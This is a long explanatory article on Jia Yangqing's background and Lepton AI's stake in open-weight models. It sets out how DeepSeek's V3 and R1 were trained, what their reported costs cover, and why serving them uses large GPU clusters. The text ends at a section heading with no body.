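# Jia Yangqing's commentary on DeepSeek V3 and R1

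## Who Jia Yangqing is and what he was commenting on

Jia Yangqing is a Chinese computer scientist who wrote Caffe, an early and widely used software framework for neural networks. In December 2024 and January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released the language models V3 and R1, he was running Lepton AI, a start-up that rented out computing power for AI. Anyone could download the two models, and DeepSeek reported a low training cost for V3. Both facts mattered to a company like Lepton, which made money by running other people's models. A search found no posts by Jia on V3 or R1, and his statements on open models and computing costs that have known dates are from before V3's release.

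### From Caffe to Lepton AI

Jia studied at Tsinghua University in Beijing and then at the University of California, Berkeley, where he took his doctorate in 2014 under the computer-vision researcher Trevor Darrell, according to the Mathematics Genealogy Project's *Yangqing Jia*. As a doctoral student he wrote Caffe, a deep-learning framework, and published its source code. Such a framework saves researchers a lot of work. They describe the layers of a network, and the framework does the arithmetic on graphics processors (GPUs) and works out how to adjust the network after each mistake. Microsoft, Yahoo and Nvidia adopted Caffe, according to Wallstreetcn's *After a year of entrepreneurship in Silicon Valley* (2024).

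After Berkeley he joined Google Brain, Google's deep-learning group, and worked on its framework TensorFlow. He then moved to Facebook, where he led Caffe2, a successor to Caffe. In 2018 the company merged Caffe2 into PyTorch, which has since become the usual tool for AI research. He also contributed to ONNX, a file format that Facebook and Microsoft launched in 2017 so that a model built in one framework could run in another.

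Alibaba hired him in 2019. According to O'Reilly's speaker profile, *Yangqing Jia*, he led its AI and big-data organisation, which served Alibaba's own businesses and its cloud customers. Much of that work had little to do with language models. Alongside its AI services, the organisation sold managed versions of Spark and Flink, open-source systems for processing large volumes of data. TechNode (2023) reported that he resigned in March 2023, when he was a vice president of Alibaba and head of the cloud division's computing platform unit.

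He founded Lepton later that year with Bai Junjie and Li Xiang, two former directors at Alibaba Cloud. According to 梦晨's *贾扬清离开英伟达再创业！GLM-5.2速度飙6.3倍，一句话造的推理引擎* (2026), Jia went into infrastructure while Chinese founders were crowding into training large models. Lepton rented servers with Nvidia GPUs from cloud companies, rather than running its own data centres, and rented them on to customers with software for putting models online and managing them. The Chinese technology outlet 智东西's *曝贾扬清离开英伟达！公司去年48亿卖身* (2026) calls the company a GPU reseller, names the American start-up Together AI as a direct competitor, and puts its staff at about 20 when Nvidia bought it in 2025.

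### Why Lepton had a stake in open models

A language model is a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers called parameters or weights. It processes text as tokens, each roughly a short word or part of one. Training sets the parameters. The model predicts the next token in a text, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly to make the correct token more likely. This repeats over trillions of tokens. Inference is the use of the finished model to answer requests, and companies that sell it usually bill by the token.

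An inference provider like Lepton needs models that it can legally and physically run. OpenAI and Anthropic kept their weights private (Fortune, 2025), so Lepton could not run GPT-4 on its own servers. It could run open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone may download and use, whether or not the developer also publishes the training data and code. Improvements in open models therefore improved what Lepton could offer without Lepton paying for the research.

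Jia made the commercial case himself in a closed-door talk to visiting Chinese entrepreneurs. Tencent Technology wrote up the talk, and Wallstreetcn carried the write-up in English in March 2024. His example was Llama 2 7B, an open model from Meta with 7 billion parameters. A server with one of Nvidia's smaller data-centre chips, the A10, rented for about $0.60 an hour, or $5,256 a year, and produced up to 2,500 tokens a second. He put the resulting cost at $0.10 to $0.30 per million tokens.

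The figures are consistent if the server is idle for part of the day. At peak speed it would produce 9 million tokens an hour, at a cost of less than $0.07 per million. Jia's range corresponds to a server that is busy between roughly a fifth and two thirds of the time. Usage largely determines an inference provider's economics, because the provider pays rent every hour and its cost per token depends on how many customers share the server.

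Jia estimated that a chatbot needs to produce about 20 tokens a second to feel comfortable, which is already faster than most people read. A server that handles many requests in one batch produces more tokens in total, though each user waits a little longer for theirs. By his numbers, one A10 at its peak could serve about 125 readers at once. He conceded that getting enough traffic to fill a server was a chicken-and-egg problem, and he described how North American companies dealt with it. They began with a closed model such as OpenAI's, spent a few thousand dollars on hundreds of millions of tokens, and kept the data. They then used it to fine-tune a smaller open model, which means giving the model a short extra round of training on specialised material. At this second stage, they became possible customers for Lepton.

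Some of Jia's argument was weaker than his arithmetic. He said that fine-tuned models of 7 or 13 billion parameters could be more than ten times as cost-effective as closed ones, but the published version gives no price for a closed model and at one point compares a cost per million tokens with a cost per hour. His evidence on quality was an anecdote in which a general model declined to answer a question about Apple's latest results, while a 7-billion-parameter model that his team had tuned on the financial reports of North American listed companies answered in the style of a chief financial officer. That style doesn't make the answer accurate, and the general model might have done well if Apple's report had been pasted into the question.

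In the same talk, he said that six months earlier he had expected open models to catch up with closed ones quickly, but that he now expected a lasting gap, roughly the distance between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. That was awkward for the head of a company like Lepton to tell a room of potential customers, which makes it more credible as his real opinion at the time rather than promotion. It is also the best available baseline for judging what V3 changed, since it was his published estimate of open models nine months before DeepSeek's release.

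### DeepSeek and its two models

DeepSeek came out of High-Flyer, a hedge fund that Liang Wenfeng founded in 2015 and that uses computer models to trade. High-Flyer began buying and building systems based on Nvidia GPUs in 2019, well before most Chinese firms, according to Fortune's (2025) profile of Liang. In April 2023 the fund announced that it would expand beyond investment into artificial general intelligence, and DeepSeek followed as a separate research group. Fortune dates its creation to May 2023; Schneider, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek*, give July and add that the company had taken no outside money.

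DeepSeek's computing was also largely its own. *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi et al., 2025) says the company mostly runs its own data centres. Stanford FSI's *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock* says DeepSeek probably also had access to Chinese and foreign cloud services. The two accounts are compatible, but they don't establish how much of its work ran on rented machines.

V3 was the third generation of a series whose first model DeepSeek described in a January 2024 technical report. According to the overview *The DeepSeek Series*, V2 followed later that year with changes to the architecture that saved memory and made training more efficient, and V3 enlarged the same design. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens at a stated cost of $5.58 million and published its weights on 26 December 2024. *DeepSeek Ups the Open Weights Ante* reports that V3 outscored Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's largest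 open model, and OpenAI's GPT-4o on key benchmarks. Jia's comparison had used the older GPT-4, so the gap he described had closed, at least on those tests.

V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion of them for any one token. The technology outlet Maginative puts this at the technical core of the model. The design is a mixture of experts. In an ordinary, "dense" network every parameter takes part in processing every token. A mixture of experts divides most layers into many small sub-networks, the experts, and adds a router that scores them for each token as it arrives. The few experts with the highest scores process the token, and the layer adds up their results, weighted by score:

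output = g₁E₁(x) + g₂E₂(x) + … , summed over the chosen experts only

Here x is the token's internal representation, Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i for x, and gᵢ is the weight the router assigns to that expert. In V3, some experts also process every token, regardless of the router's output.

V3 uses about 5.5 per cent of its parameters, called the active parameters, to process each token. The amount of arithmetic per token depends mainly on the number of active parameters. Llama 3.1 405B is dense, so it uses about eleven times as many parameters per token as V3. But all 671 billion of V3's parameters have to stay in memory the GPUs can access, because the next token may use any of the experts. V3 is almost a hundred times the size of the 7-billion-parameter model in Jia's talk, which ran on a single cheap card.

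R1 followed on 20 January 2025. Feng, in the South China Morning Post, described its abilities as comparable to those of OpenAI's closed models. DeepSeek made R1 by training V3's base model further, so the two have the same architecture and size. The further training taught R1 to reason at length before it answers, mainly through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and an algorithm strengthens the behavior that earned a reward.

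DeepSeek first tried this in a pure form. For a model called R1-Zero it skipped the customary stage in which a model imitates worked examples, and relied on reinforcement learning alone, as 张 (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1是怎样炼成的？*, explains. The algorithm was group relative policy optimisation. For each question the model writes a group of answers, and a program scores them, for instance by checking the final result of a sum. The algorithm then compares each answer with the rest of its group:

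advantage = (answer's score − group's average score) ÷ group's standard deviation

Suppose two of eight answers are right and score 1, while the other six score 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes the right answers more probable and the wrong ones less so. Older methods needed a second network to estimate an answer's expected score. This method uses the group's average instead, which saves memory and computation.

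R1-Zero learned to reason, but its writing was hard to follow and sometimes switched between languages. DeepSeek therefore began R1's training with a small set of readable worked examples, then alternated reinforcement learning with further fine-tuning. R1 writes many more tokens per question than V3 does, so it takes more computation to run and costs users more.

V3's licence let anyone use the weights, but not for military applications, harming minors, generating false information or some similar purposes. DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence, which permits nearly any use, including commercial resale. "Open weights" is a more exact description of both models than "open source", the term much of the press used, because DeepSeek did not publish the training data.

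### The record of Jia's statements

Jia has written in public on X and more privately on WeChat, the Chinese messaging service, and the difference affects what an outsider can check. A post on X has an address and a date. A post to WeChat's Moments feed normally reaches only the author's contacts, so other people tend to meet it as a screenshot or a quotation in a news story, perhaps cropped or translated. These are the statements that can be dated at least to a year:

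- March 2023, WeChat. Jia confirmed that he was leaving Alibaba for "the next career challenge" and praised what cloud computing contributes to society. TechNode quotes the post in English.
- 2023, an article. He responded to the claim of the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz that infrastructure companies were the biggest winners in generative AI, and said that to win they would have to design their infrastructure more intelligently. Wallstreetcn quotes the remark in English translation.
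- March 2024, the talk on costs and open models. The Chinese write-up is Tencent Technology's, and Wallstreetcn's English version is a somewhat rough translation of it.
- July 2026, X. He announced Intent Lab, the company he founded after leaving Nvidia, and argued that a real distance remains between code that runs and software that a business would keep in production for years. 梦晨 reports the post in Chinese and links to the original.

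Other engineers' first reactions to V3 are easier to document. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, wrote on X on release day that DeepSeek had trained a frontier-grade model on "a joke of a budget", which he gave as 2,048 GPUs for two months and $6 million. On New Year's Day Jim Fan, a research scientist at Nvidia, called DeepSeek the year's "biggest dark horse" among open models, and Jiang and Perez (2025) built *Meet DeepSeek* around his post. Fan said a shortage of resources had forced the company to reinvent its methods.

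## What DeepSeek's training cost figure covers and how the saving was made

Karpathy's $6 million is rounded from the $5.576 million training cost DeepSeek gave for V3. That figure is an estimate of what the computing would have cost to rent at an assumed price, although DeepSeek ran mostly on its own machines. Jia is not known to have commented on this cost or on why DeepSeek succeeded.

### How DeepSeek arrived at $5.576 million

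DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 Nvidia H800 GPUs. The H800 is a version of the H100 with slower links between chips, which Nvidia made for the Chinese market to comply with US export rules. In the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek counted the GPU-hours (one graphics processor used for one hour) in each stage of training and priced them at $2 each.

| Stage | H800 GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
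|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| Context extension | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5,576,000 |

Pre-training, the long first stage, covered all 14.8 trillion tokens. The cluster took 3.7 days per trillion tokens, or about 55 days in all. Context extension then trained the model to handle longer inputs, up to 128,000 tokens, and post-training taught it to answer in the way users want.

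An outsider can check the pre-training hours with a standard rule of thumb:

operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens = 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per active parameter for each token. Reading the token takes one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations. Spread over 2.664 million GPU-hours, the total comes to about 340 trillion operations per second for each GPU. An H800 can in theory do roughly 990 trillion with 16-bit numbers and twice that with 8-bit ones, so V3's rate is between a sixth and a third of the maximum, which is believable for a large training run. If DeepSeek had reported a fifth of the hours, its GPUs would have had to run close to their theoretical 8-bit limit throughout. The check relies on DeepSeek's token count, which outsiders can't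 verify without the training data.

DeepSeek stated in the same report that the total excludes "prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data". An ablation experiment removes or changes one part of a design to see how much it matters. The total covers only GPU time, so it also excludes salaries and the cost of gathering data.

The report gives enough detail to estimate the cost of one of the excluded experiments. Before training V3 with 8-bit numbers, DeepSeek tried the method on two smaller models, for about a trillion tokens each, and compared the results with 16-bit training. The larger model was similar to V2, which had about 21 billion active parameters. V3 took 180,000 GPU-hours per trillion tokens, so a run of this model would take about 100,000 after adjusting for its smaller size. The comparison needed two such runs, so it probably cost $400,000 or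 more, well above the table's figure for context extension.

The $10,000 figure for post-training looks similarly incomplete. At that stage, DeepSeek taught V3 to reason partly by training it on the output of an R1-series model, and $10,000 can hardly have covered the cost of making that model too.

Many people misread the total. Fortune (2026) wrote that DeepSeek had trained V3 on "just $5.6 million worth of processors". That is about $2,700 for each of the 2,048 GPUs, enough to rent an H800 for eight weeks but far too little to buy one. Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* at first described the numbers in circulation as not yet true, then added a correction because the complaint applied to the public reaction, and DeepSeek had been open about what the figure excluded. Others took the figure as the cost of R1, a mistake that a Chinese article on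 WeChat, translated by Geopolitechs, corrected.

DeepSeek gave a separate training cost for R1 in September 2025, when Nature published a peer-reviewed paper on the model. The cost was $294,000, using 512 H800s, according to ITPro's *DeepSeek’s R1 model training costs pour cold water*. At $2 per GPU-hour, that is 147,000 GPU-hours, or 12 days on 512 chips. A summary in Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* gave the cost of making the model as $300,000. But DeepSeek built R1 on V3's base model, and the training runs for the two together cost about $5.9 million, again excluding research.

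### Where the saving came from

When V3 was released, the software developer Simon Willison noted that Meta had used about 11 times as many GPU-hours to train Llama 3.1 405B, the dense model that V3 outscored. Llama also has about 11 times as many active parameters, and Meta trained it on a similar amount of text, about 15 trillion tokens, so the difference in active parameters could account for nearly all of the difference in hours. Each of Meta's GPUs did about as much arithmetic per second as each of DeepSeek's, even though Meta trained in 16-bit and DeepSeek mostly in 8-bit. This suggests that V3's other training techniques mainly made up for the overheads of training a sparse model on chips with slow links, rather than adding a large saving of their own.

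**Sparse experts.** A dense model with 37 billion parameters would have cost about as much to train as V3 but performed worse, because V3's 671 billion parameters can store far more. Google researchers had published sparse-expert designs years earlier. The difficulty is keeping all the experts in use. Early in training, the router may by chance select a few of them more often. Those experts then get more training and higher scores, so the router selects them even more often, and the rest learn little.

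The usual remedy is to add a penalty for uneven use to the quantity that training minimises. The model then has two goals, and a strong penalty makes it worse at predicting text. DeepSeek instead gave each expert an adjustable handicap, bᵢ:

the router picks the experts with the highest sᵢ + bᵢ, then weights their outputs by sᵢ alone

Here sᵢ is the score for how well expert i suits the token. After every training step, the software lowers bᵢ slightly for each overloaded expert and raises it slightly for each underused one. An overloaded expert gradually loses some borderline tokens to other experts, but bᵢ does not affect how much an expert's output counts once the router has chosen it. DeepSeek also kept a very small penalty to prevent extreme imbalance within a single text.

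**8-bit arithmetic.** Storing a number in 8 bits instead of 16 halves the memory it takes and, in theory, doubles the speed of the multiplications that make up most of the work. But 8 bits can represent only a narrow range of sizes. Software normally scales a whole block of numbers so that the largest just fits, and if that number is very large, the small ones round to zero. DeepSeek scaled in small groups, 128 values at a time for the data passing through the network and squares of 128 by 128 for the weights, so an outlier affects only its own group.

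A second problem was that the H800 chip keeps only about 14 bits of the running total when it adds up long lists of 8-bit products. In DeepSeek's preliminary test, with 4,096 products in each sum, this caused errors of up to nearly 2 per cent. Its engineers therefore moved the running total to more precise 32-bit storage after every 128 products. They also kept the most sensitive parts of the model, including the router and the attention calculations, at higher precision. In the trials on the two smaller models, the training error stayed within 0.25 per cent of the 16-bit version's.

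**Overlapping communication with computation.** V3's experts did not all fit on one GPU, so DeepSeek spread them over 64 GPUs in eight servers. At each layer with experts, a token's data has to travel to the GPUs that hold its chosen experts, and the results have to come back. DeepSeek found that these transfers took about as long as the computation. If the GPUs had waited for the data each time instead of computing during the transfers, pre-training would have taken roughly twice as long and cost another $5 million.

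DeepSeek's solution, a schedule called DualPipe, processes two batches of text at once. One moves forward through the network to produce predictions while the other moves backward to produce corrections. The schedule splits the work on each batch into pieces: attention, sending tokens to experts, the experts' computation and collecting the results. It arranges these so that the GPU computes for one batch while data for the other is in transit.

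This works only if the transfers can finish while the GPUs are computing. Links inside a server carried 160 gigabytes a second and links between servers only 50, so DeepSeek sent each token to at most four servers. A token crosses the slower link once per server, and the faster links inside then carry it to the right GPUs. DeepSeek also reserved a small part of every GPU for moving data. Faster links would have made much of this effort unnecessary.

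**Compressed attention memory.** Attention relates each token in a text to the earlier ones. As a model writes, it stores intermediate results for the text already read in a key-value cache, so that it doesn't have to process that text again. V3 stores a short compressed version and expands it when needed. *How DeepSeek Did It* gives the cache size as about 70 kilobytes per token for V3, 328 for Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 and 516 for Llama 3.1. For a text of 100,000 tokens, V3 needs about 7 gigabytes and Llama more than 50. A model in training processes a whole text at once and keeps no such cache, so the technique mostly lowers the cost of serving V3 and accounts for little of the saving behind the $5.576 million training figure.

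### What the company spent on computers

In January 2025 Patel and colleagues estimated that DeepSeek's servers had cost about $1.6 billion, nearly 300 times the V3 figure. Both numbers can be right, because the estimate covers the purchase of all the company's computing hardware, while the V3 figure is the notional rent on part of it for two months. Renting just 2,048 GPUs for a year of experiments at $2 per GPU-hour would cost about $36 million, several times as much as the V3 run. DeepSeek also needed machines for earlier models, failed ideas and its customers.

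The $1.6 billion is the less certain of the two, because it is an outside estimate of a private company's purchases. A transcript that circulated in July 2026, from a meeting DeepSeek's founder Liang Wenfeng held with investors in May, also casts doubt on it. According to Yicai Global's *DeepSeek Founder Says China’s Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*, the transcript put the company's computing at the equivalent of about 20,000 Nvidia H-series GPUs, most of them delivered in the previous two months. If so, DeepSeek had fewer than 10,000 at the start of 2026, and it is hard to see how it had owned $1.6 billion of servers a year earlier. The estimate may have included many weaker chips, or machines that belonged to High-Flyer.

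The transcript may also be wrong. Huxiu's *来自微信群的“梁文锋谈话实录”（全文）* (2026), which published it, warned that neither Liang nor DeepSeek had confirmed it, that software had transcribed and edited the recording, and that the numbers might contain errors. Even if the servers were worth a fifth of the estimate, that would be more than 50 times the cost of the V3 run.

### Whether engineering can stand in for spending

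Engineering can replace much of the spending needed to match an existing model. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of ability to about a sixth each year. At that rate, it would have roughly halved in the five months between the releases of Llama 3.1 405B and V3, but DeepSeek cut it by a factor of eleven. Part of the difference is that Meta had chosen a dense design for Llama when sparse ones were already well known, which made it easier to beat on efficiency. DeepSeek still deserves credit for making a sparse model of this size train smoothly in 8-bit on restricted chips.

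The article that Geopolitechs translated gives a less flattering explanation, that followers need less computing than pioneers. Followers know what is possible, can avoid the pioneers' dead ends, and can learn from published methods or from other models' output. This is a fair point about catching up in general, but it applies less well to the 8-bit training, which DeepSeek said nobody had shown to work on an extremely large model before.

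The same article argues that cheaper training runs do not lower total spending, because laboratories use the saving to train something better. DeepSeek's engineers seem to have thought similarly. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) describes scaling up models and computing power as the key to more intelligent systems, and efficiency lets a company with few chips scale up further.

Finding efficient methods also takes computing power. DeepSeek left the cost of its own experiments out of the $5.576 million, so the figure is a poor guide to what another company would spend to develop such a model from scratch.

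*DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng says China trails US AI* (Li, 2026) reports that Liang puts China 6 to 18 months behind the United States, mainly because it lacks computing power rather than talent. Yicai Global reports a gap of 12 to 18 months for DeepSeek itself, which works with about a twentieth of the computing power of the leading American companies. According to Huxiu's summary, Liang attributed even the talent gap largely to the shortage, because researchers with fewer chips can run fewer experiments. He was speaking to investors during a funding round of 50 billion yuan, so he had good reason to name a problem that money can solve. But he was also investing 20 billion yuan himself, which suggests that he believed his explanation.

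He also said, according to Yicai Global, that the largest models now have roughly 800 billion active parameters. Training one on V3's 14.8 trillion tokens at V3's efficiency would take about 58 million GPU-hours, or $115 million at $2 an hour. DeepSeek's methods would make such a run cheaper, but the company would still need the chips.

Chinese manufacturers are unlikely to supply enough AI chips soon. Liang was fairly optimistic about domestic chips and saw production capacity as the only real bottleneck, but that bottleneck is severe. Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, uses only Chinese-made memory, its output of computing power could stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028.

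## Why serving DeepSeek V3 takes many machines

Training V3 used 2,048 GPUs for two months. Running it takes far fewer, but its weights did not fit on a standard 2024 server with eight 80 GB GPUs. They fit on servers with newer GPUs. Large services still spread each copy of a DeepSeek model over dozens of GPUs, because each GPU can then serve more users. Jia is not known to have commented on how to run V3.

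### Fitting the model into memory

DeepSeek published V3's weights mostly as 8-bit numbers, which take one byte each:

weights: 671 billion × 1 byte = 671 GB

server: 8 GPUs × 80 GB = 640 GB

The server is 31 GB short of memory, and it also needs room for the text it is processing. The download is slightly larger, because DeepSeek's model card lists 685 billion parameters, including 14 billion for a module that predicts one extra token ahead.

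One solution was to join two servers. Google Cloud's deployment guide *使用多主机 GPU 部署进行 DeepSeek-V3 模型部署* lists V3 and R1 among the models too large for a single GPU server. Another was to rent a server with more memory. Nvidia's H200, already on sale, has 141 GB, so eight of them hold V3 with more than 450 GB to spare.

Hobbyists could even run V3 with one graphics card. KTransformers, a program from Tsinghua University, keeps most of the experts in ordinary computer memory. According to CSDN, a Chinese site for programmers, it ran V3 with 24 GB on the card and at least 382 GB of main memory. That implies the weights were compressed to between four and five bits each. It generated at most 14 tokens a second, below the 20 that Jia thought a chatbot needs to be comfortable to use.

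So a single suitable machine could run V3 from the start. Serving thousands of people at a reasonable cost is harder, and that is the better reason to use many machines.

### Why large groups of GPUs are more efficient

To write a token, a GPU has to read from memory every parameter it uses. This usually takes longer than the arithmetic, so providers process many requests in one batch and share each read among them. A mixture of experts makes this less effective. V3 has 256 experts to choose from in each expert layer, and the router picks 8 for each token, so an average expert receives only one token in 32:

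tokens per expert = batch size × 8 ÷ 256

When 32 people are waiting for their next token, the GPUs have to read almost two thirds of the experts in each layer, and most of those experts process only one or two tokens. Giving every expert 256 tokens requires a batch of 8,192 tokens. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* gives 256 tokens per expert as the usual upper limit when the model is generating text, and says that even then memory access was the bottleneck.

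Each of those 8,192 conversations also needs a key-value cache. V3's cache takes up 70 kilobytes per token, so if the conversations average 5,000 tokens, their caches take up 2.9 terabytes, more than four times as much as the weights.

Expert parallelism frees GPU memory by placing different experts on different GPUs. The experts contain about 654 billion of V3's 671 billion parameters, so a GPU that holds only a few experts has most of its memory free. In the deployment DeepSeek described for generating answers, 320 GPUs in 40 servers shared one set of experts, and each GPU held a single expert per layer. Each expert has 44 million parameters and 58 layers have experts, so the experts on each GPU take up only 2.6 GB of its 80 GB of memory.

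The main alternative is tensor parallelism, which cuts the model's matrices into slices so that several GPUs work on every token together. It works poorly with V3's compressed cache because every GPU has to store the whole cache. The developers of vLLM, an open-source program for serving models, found that it left 34 GB free on each H200. The whole group can therefore cache only what fits in 34 GB, which is about 480,000 tokens, or fewer than 100 conversations of 5,000 tokens.

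Expert parallelism adds communication between GPUs. As in training, each token's data has to travel to its chosen experts and back at every expert layer, so writing one token takes 58 round trips. The GPUs can work on one half of a batch while data for the other half is in transit, as they do in training.

That trick helps only when there is enough traffic. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025), from the developers of the serving program SGLang, reports that the trick raised output by about 25 per cent when each GPU was handling 256 conversations, but lowered it by 27 per cent when each was handling 32. A provider with few customers may do better with a simpler setup.

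### Popular experts and spare copies

The GPUs in a group also have to wait for the slowest one. Suppose 32 GPUs share a layer's experts and each receives 1,000 tokens on average, but one holds a popular expert and receives 2,000. The layer takes as long as that GPU needs, so the others are idle about half the time.

DeepSeek balanced the use of experts during training, but only on average over the training data. A service whose customers mostly write code, for example, will use some experts much more than others. LMSYS found in its sample data that a small group of experts handled much of the processing, while most were rarely used.

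A redundant expert reduces the load on the busy GPU. Say the popular expert accounts for 1,100 of that GPU's 2,000 tokens, and another GPU has only 600. The software puts a copy of the expert on the second GPU and sends half of the 1,100 tokens there. The loads become 1,450 and 1,150, and if no other GPU is busier, the layer finishes in about a quarter less time. The copy takes up 44 MB of memory, and the provider doesn't have to duplicate the other 255 experts in the layer.

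For reading prompts, DeepSeek used 32 GPUs and added 32 copies of experts to the 256 originals in each layer, making 288 experts, or nine per GPU. The software counted how many tokens each expert received and periodically changed which experts were copied, for example every ten minutes. For writing responses, 256 of the 320 GPUs held the original experts, and the other 64 held copies and the shared expert that processes every token.

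In LMSYS's tests, such balancing multiplied throughput by 1.49 for reading and 2.54 for writing. These figures are favourable because the team chose the copies using data that resembled the test, whereas live traffic changes between adjustments. SGLang has since added a method that balances individual batches, described in LMSYS's *Improving DeepEP MoE Load Balance in SGLang with Waterfill and LPLB* (2026). The method counts the tokens bound for each expert and solves a small optimisation problem to divide them among the copies.

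### Reading on some machines, writing on others

A model can process all the tokens of a prompt at once because they already exist. This keeps a GPU's arithmetic units busy. The model has to generate the answer one token at a time because each token depends on the one before, and this mostly keeps the GPU's memory busy.

If the same GPUs process prompts and generate answers, a new prompt interrupts the answers in progress. Expert parallelism makes this worse because any token may need an expert on any GPU. As vLLM's developers point out, one long prompt can therefore delay the entire group.

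DeepSeek therefore used separate groups of servers for reading prompts and writing answers, and SGLang does the same. When a request arrives, a writing server sets aside memory for it. A reading server processes the prompt, builds the key-value cache and sends it to the writing server, which then produces the answer. The cache for a 2,000-token prompt is about 140 MB, which takes around 3 milliseconds to send over a 50 GB/s link. Llama 3.1's larger cache would take seven times as long.

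The provider can also choose the number of servers for each job separately. According to DeepSeek, the smallest complete installation had 32 GPUs for reading and 320 for writing, a total of 44 servers.

### What caching saves

A service can keep the key-value cache after it finishes an answer. A chatbot normally receives the whole conversation again with each new message, and an AI agent, which carries out a task in many steps, may send the same instructions and files dozens of times. If the service has kept the cache, it only has to process the new text.

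Caching already mattered for V3 and R1. Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism* gives DeepSeek's input rate as 73,700 tokens a second per server, including cached text. LMSYS gives about 32,200 excluding cached text, so the cache supplied about 56 per cent of the input.

By December 2026 the share was much higher. Science and Technology Daily's *DeepSeek再开源 国产算力再提速* (2026) reports a hit rate of 97.2 per cent for a newer model, V4.1 Flash, on Huawei's Ascend chips. The average input was 98,400 tokens, so the servers had to process only about 2,800 new tokens per request. In *DeepSeek开源生产级昇腾推理代码* (2026), DeepSeek announced a median wait of 277 milliseconds for the first token, then 138 tokens a second. The high hit rate explains much of this speed. A translation service that received a new document each time would benefit little.

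Such a high hit rate also takes a lot of storage. A returning user's request may go to a different server, so all the servers need access to the caches. Wallstreetcn reports that DeepSeek has about 100 pebibytes (roughly 113 million gigabytes) of storage for them, and keeps an agent's cache for three days and a chatbot's for seven. Zhong Xinlong, a researcher at the Chinese institute CCID, told Science and Technology Daily that the code DeepSeek released does not include all of this caching system. Other companies will have to build part of it to get similar results.

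### What the tests found

In May 2025, LMSYS tested V3 on 12 servers with eight H100s each. With 2,000-token prompts, each server processed 52,300 input tokens a second or generated 22,300 output tokens a second. LMSYS tested input and output separately, each time assuming unlimited capacity for the other. The input test used four servers and the output test used nine, one more in total than the cluster had, so the two figures don't describe a complete service running at full speed.

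When LMSYS divided the same cluster into six groups of 16 GPUs using the older method, tensor parallelism, writing was 5.2 times slower and reading up to 3.3 times slower than with its expert-parallel setup. V3 fitted in memory both ways, so the gain was entirely in speed. Expert parallelism doesn't explain all of it, because the faster setup also separated reading from writing and used better arithmetic routines. But LMSYS attributes the gain in writing largely to batches four times as large, which expert parallelism made room for.

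| Test | GPUs | Workload | Output tokens per second per GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's live service, early 2025 | H800, 18 servers for writing | V3 and R1, about 5,000 tokens in the cache | 1,850 |
| LMSYS, May 2025 | H100, 9 servers for writing | V3, 2,000-token prompts | 2,785 |
| vLLM, December 2025 | H200, several servers | DeepSeek models, production-like | 2,200 |

The workloads in the table differ too much to rank the programs by these figures. The vLLM figure rose from about 1,500 in earlier tests, so better software alone increased output by nearly half on the same type of GPU.

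High throughput meant slower responses for each user. In the LMSYS test, each GPU generated 256 answers at once, so each user waited 2 to 5 seconds for the first token and then received about 11 tokens a second, roughly half the speed Jia considered comfortable. Laboratory tests also show higher speeds than live services reach. In DeepSeek's own published test, the model read input about twice as fast as it does in the live service.

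### Whether bigger GPUs remove the need

Nvidia's B300 has 288 GB of memory. According to vLLM's *DeepSeek-V3.2 on GB300*, two B300s can hold R1, which is the same size as V3, if the weights are compressed to four bits. V3.2, a later model in the series, needs four in 8-bit form. Either model fits easily in one server, so memory no longer forces anyone who can get these chips to use several machines. On Huawei's older machines, the 8-bit version of V3.2 needs two servers with eight 64 GB chips each, or one with sixteen, according to vLLM's *DeepSeek-V3.2*.

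The pair of Nvidia GPUs was also fast. With 2,000-token prompts and 1,000-token answers, each GPU produced 3,072 tokens a second while doing both the reading and the writing. Based on the LMSYS figures, an H100 in a large group would produce about 1,500 on the same workload once its share of the reading is included, so the newer pair is about twice as fast per chip.

The newer chip should do better than that, though. It has more than twice the H100's memory speed and, according to vLLM, 7.5 times its arithmetic capacity, partly because it can calculate with 4-bit numbers. Some of the shortfall may be due to tuning, since the vLLM team aimed for reproducible results rather than records. The test shows that two B300s can serve R1 well, but it doesn't rule out that a large group of them would serve it better.

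The vLLM team saw throughput fluctuate even with two GPUs, because experts were used unevenly. It also found that running reading and writing on separate GPUs still helped under load. With 256 requests at once, V3.2 took less than 60 milliseconds per token this way and more than 80 when the two shared GPUs. The main benefit was steadier speed for users, and the team warned that output per GPU might not be the highest.

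DeepSeek's own practice is stronger evidence that model size is not the main reason for using large groups of chips. In July 2026 it released a version of V4 Flash that Willison lists at 167 GB, small enough to fit on a single B300. V4.1 Flash, from the same line, is probably similar in size. Yet according to Wallstreetcn, DeepSeek generates that model's answers on "supernodes" of 64 to 128 chips and uses ordinary eight-chip servers only to read prompts. A supernode connects its chips so closely that it works much like one very large machine. This makes expert parallelism easier, but the experts are still spread over many chips.

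Software can be a bigger obstacle than memory. Eight of AMD's MI355X chips have enough memory for the larger V4 Pro, so a provider could run it on one server. But SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance* found that distributed inference, which makes large services efficient, still did not work for that model on AMD's GPUs in either SGLang or vLLM.

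## What open weights meant for inference providers and cloud demand

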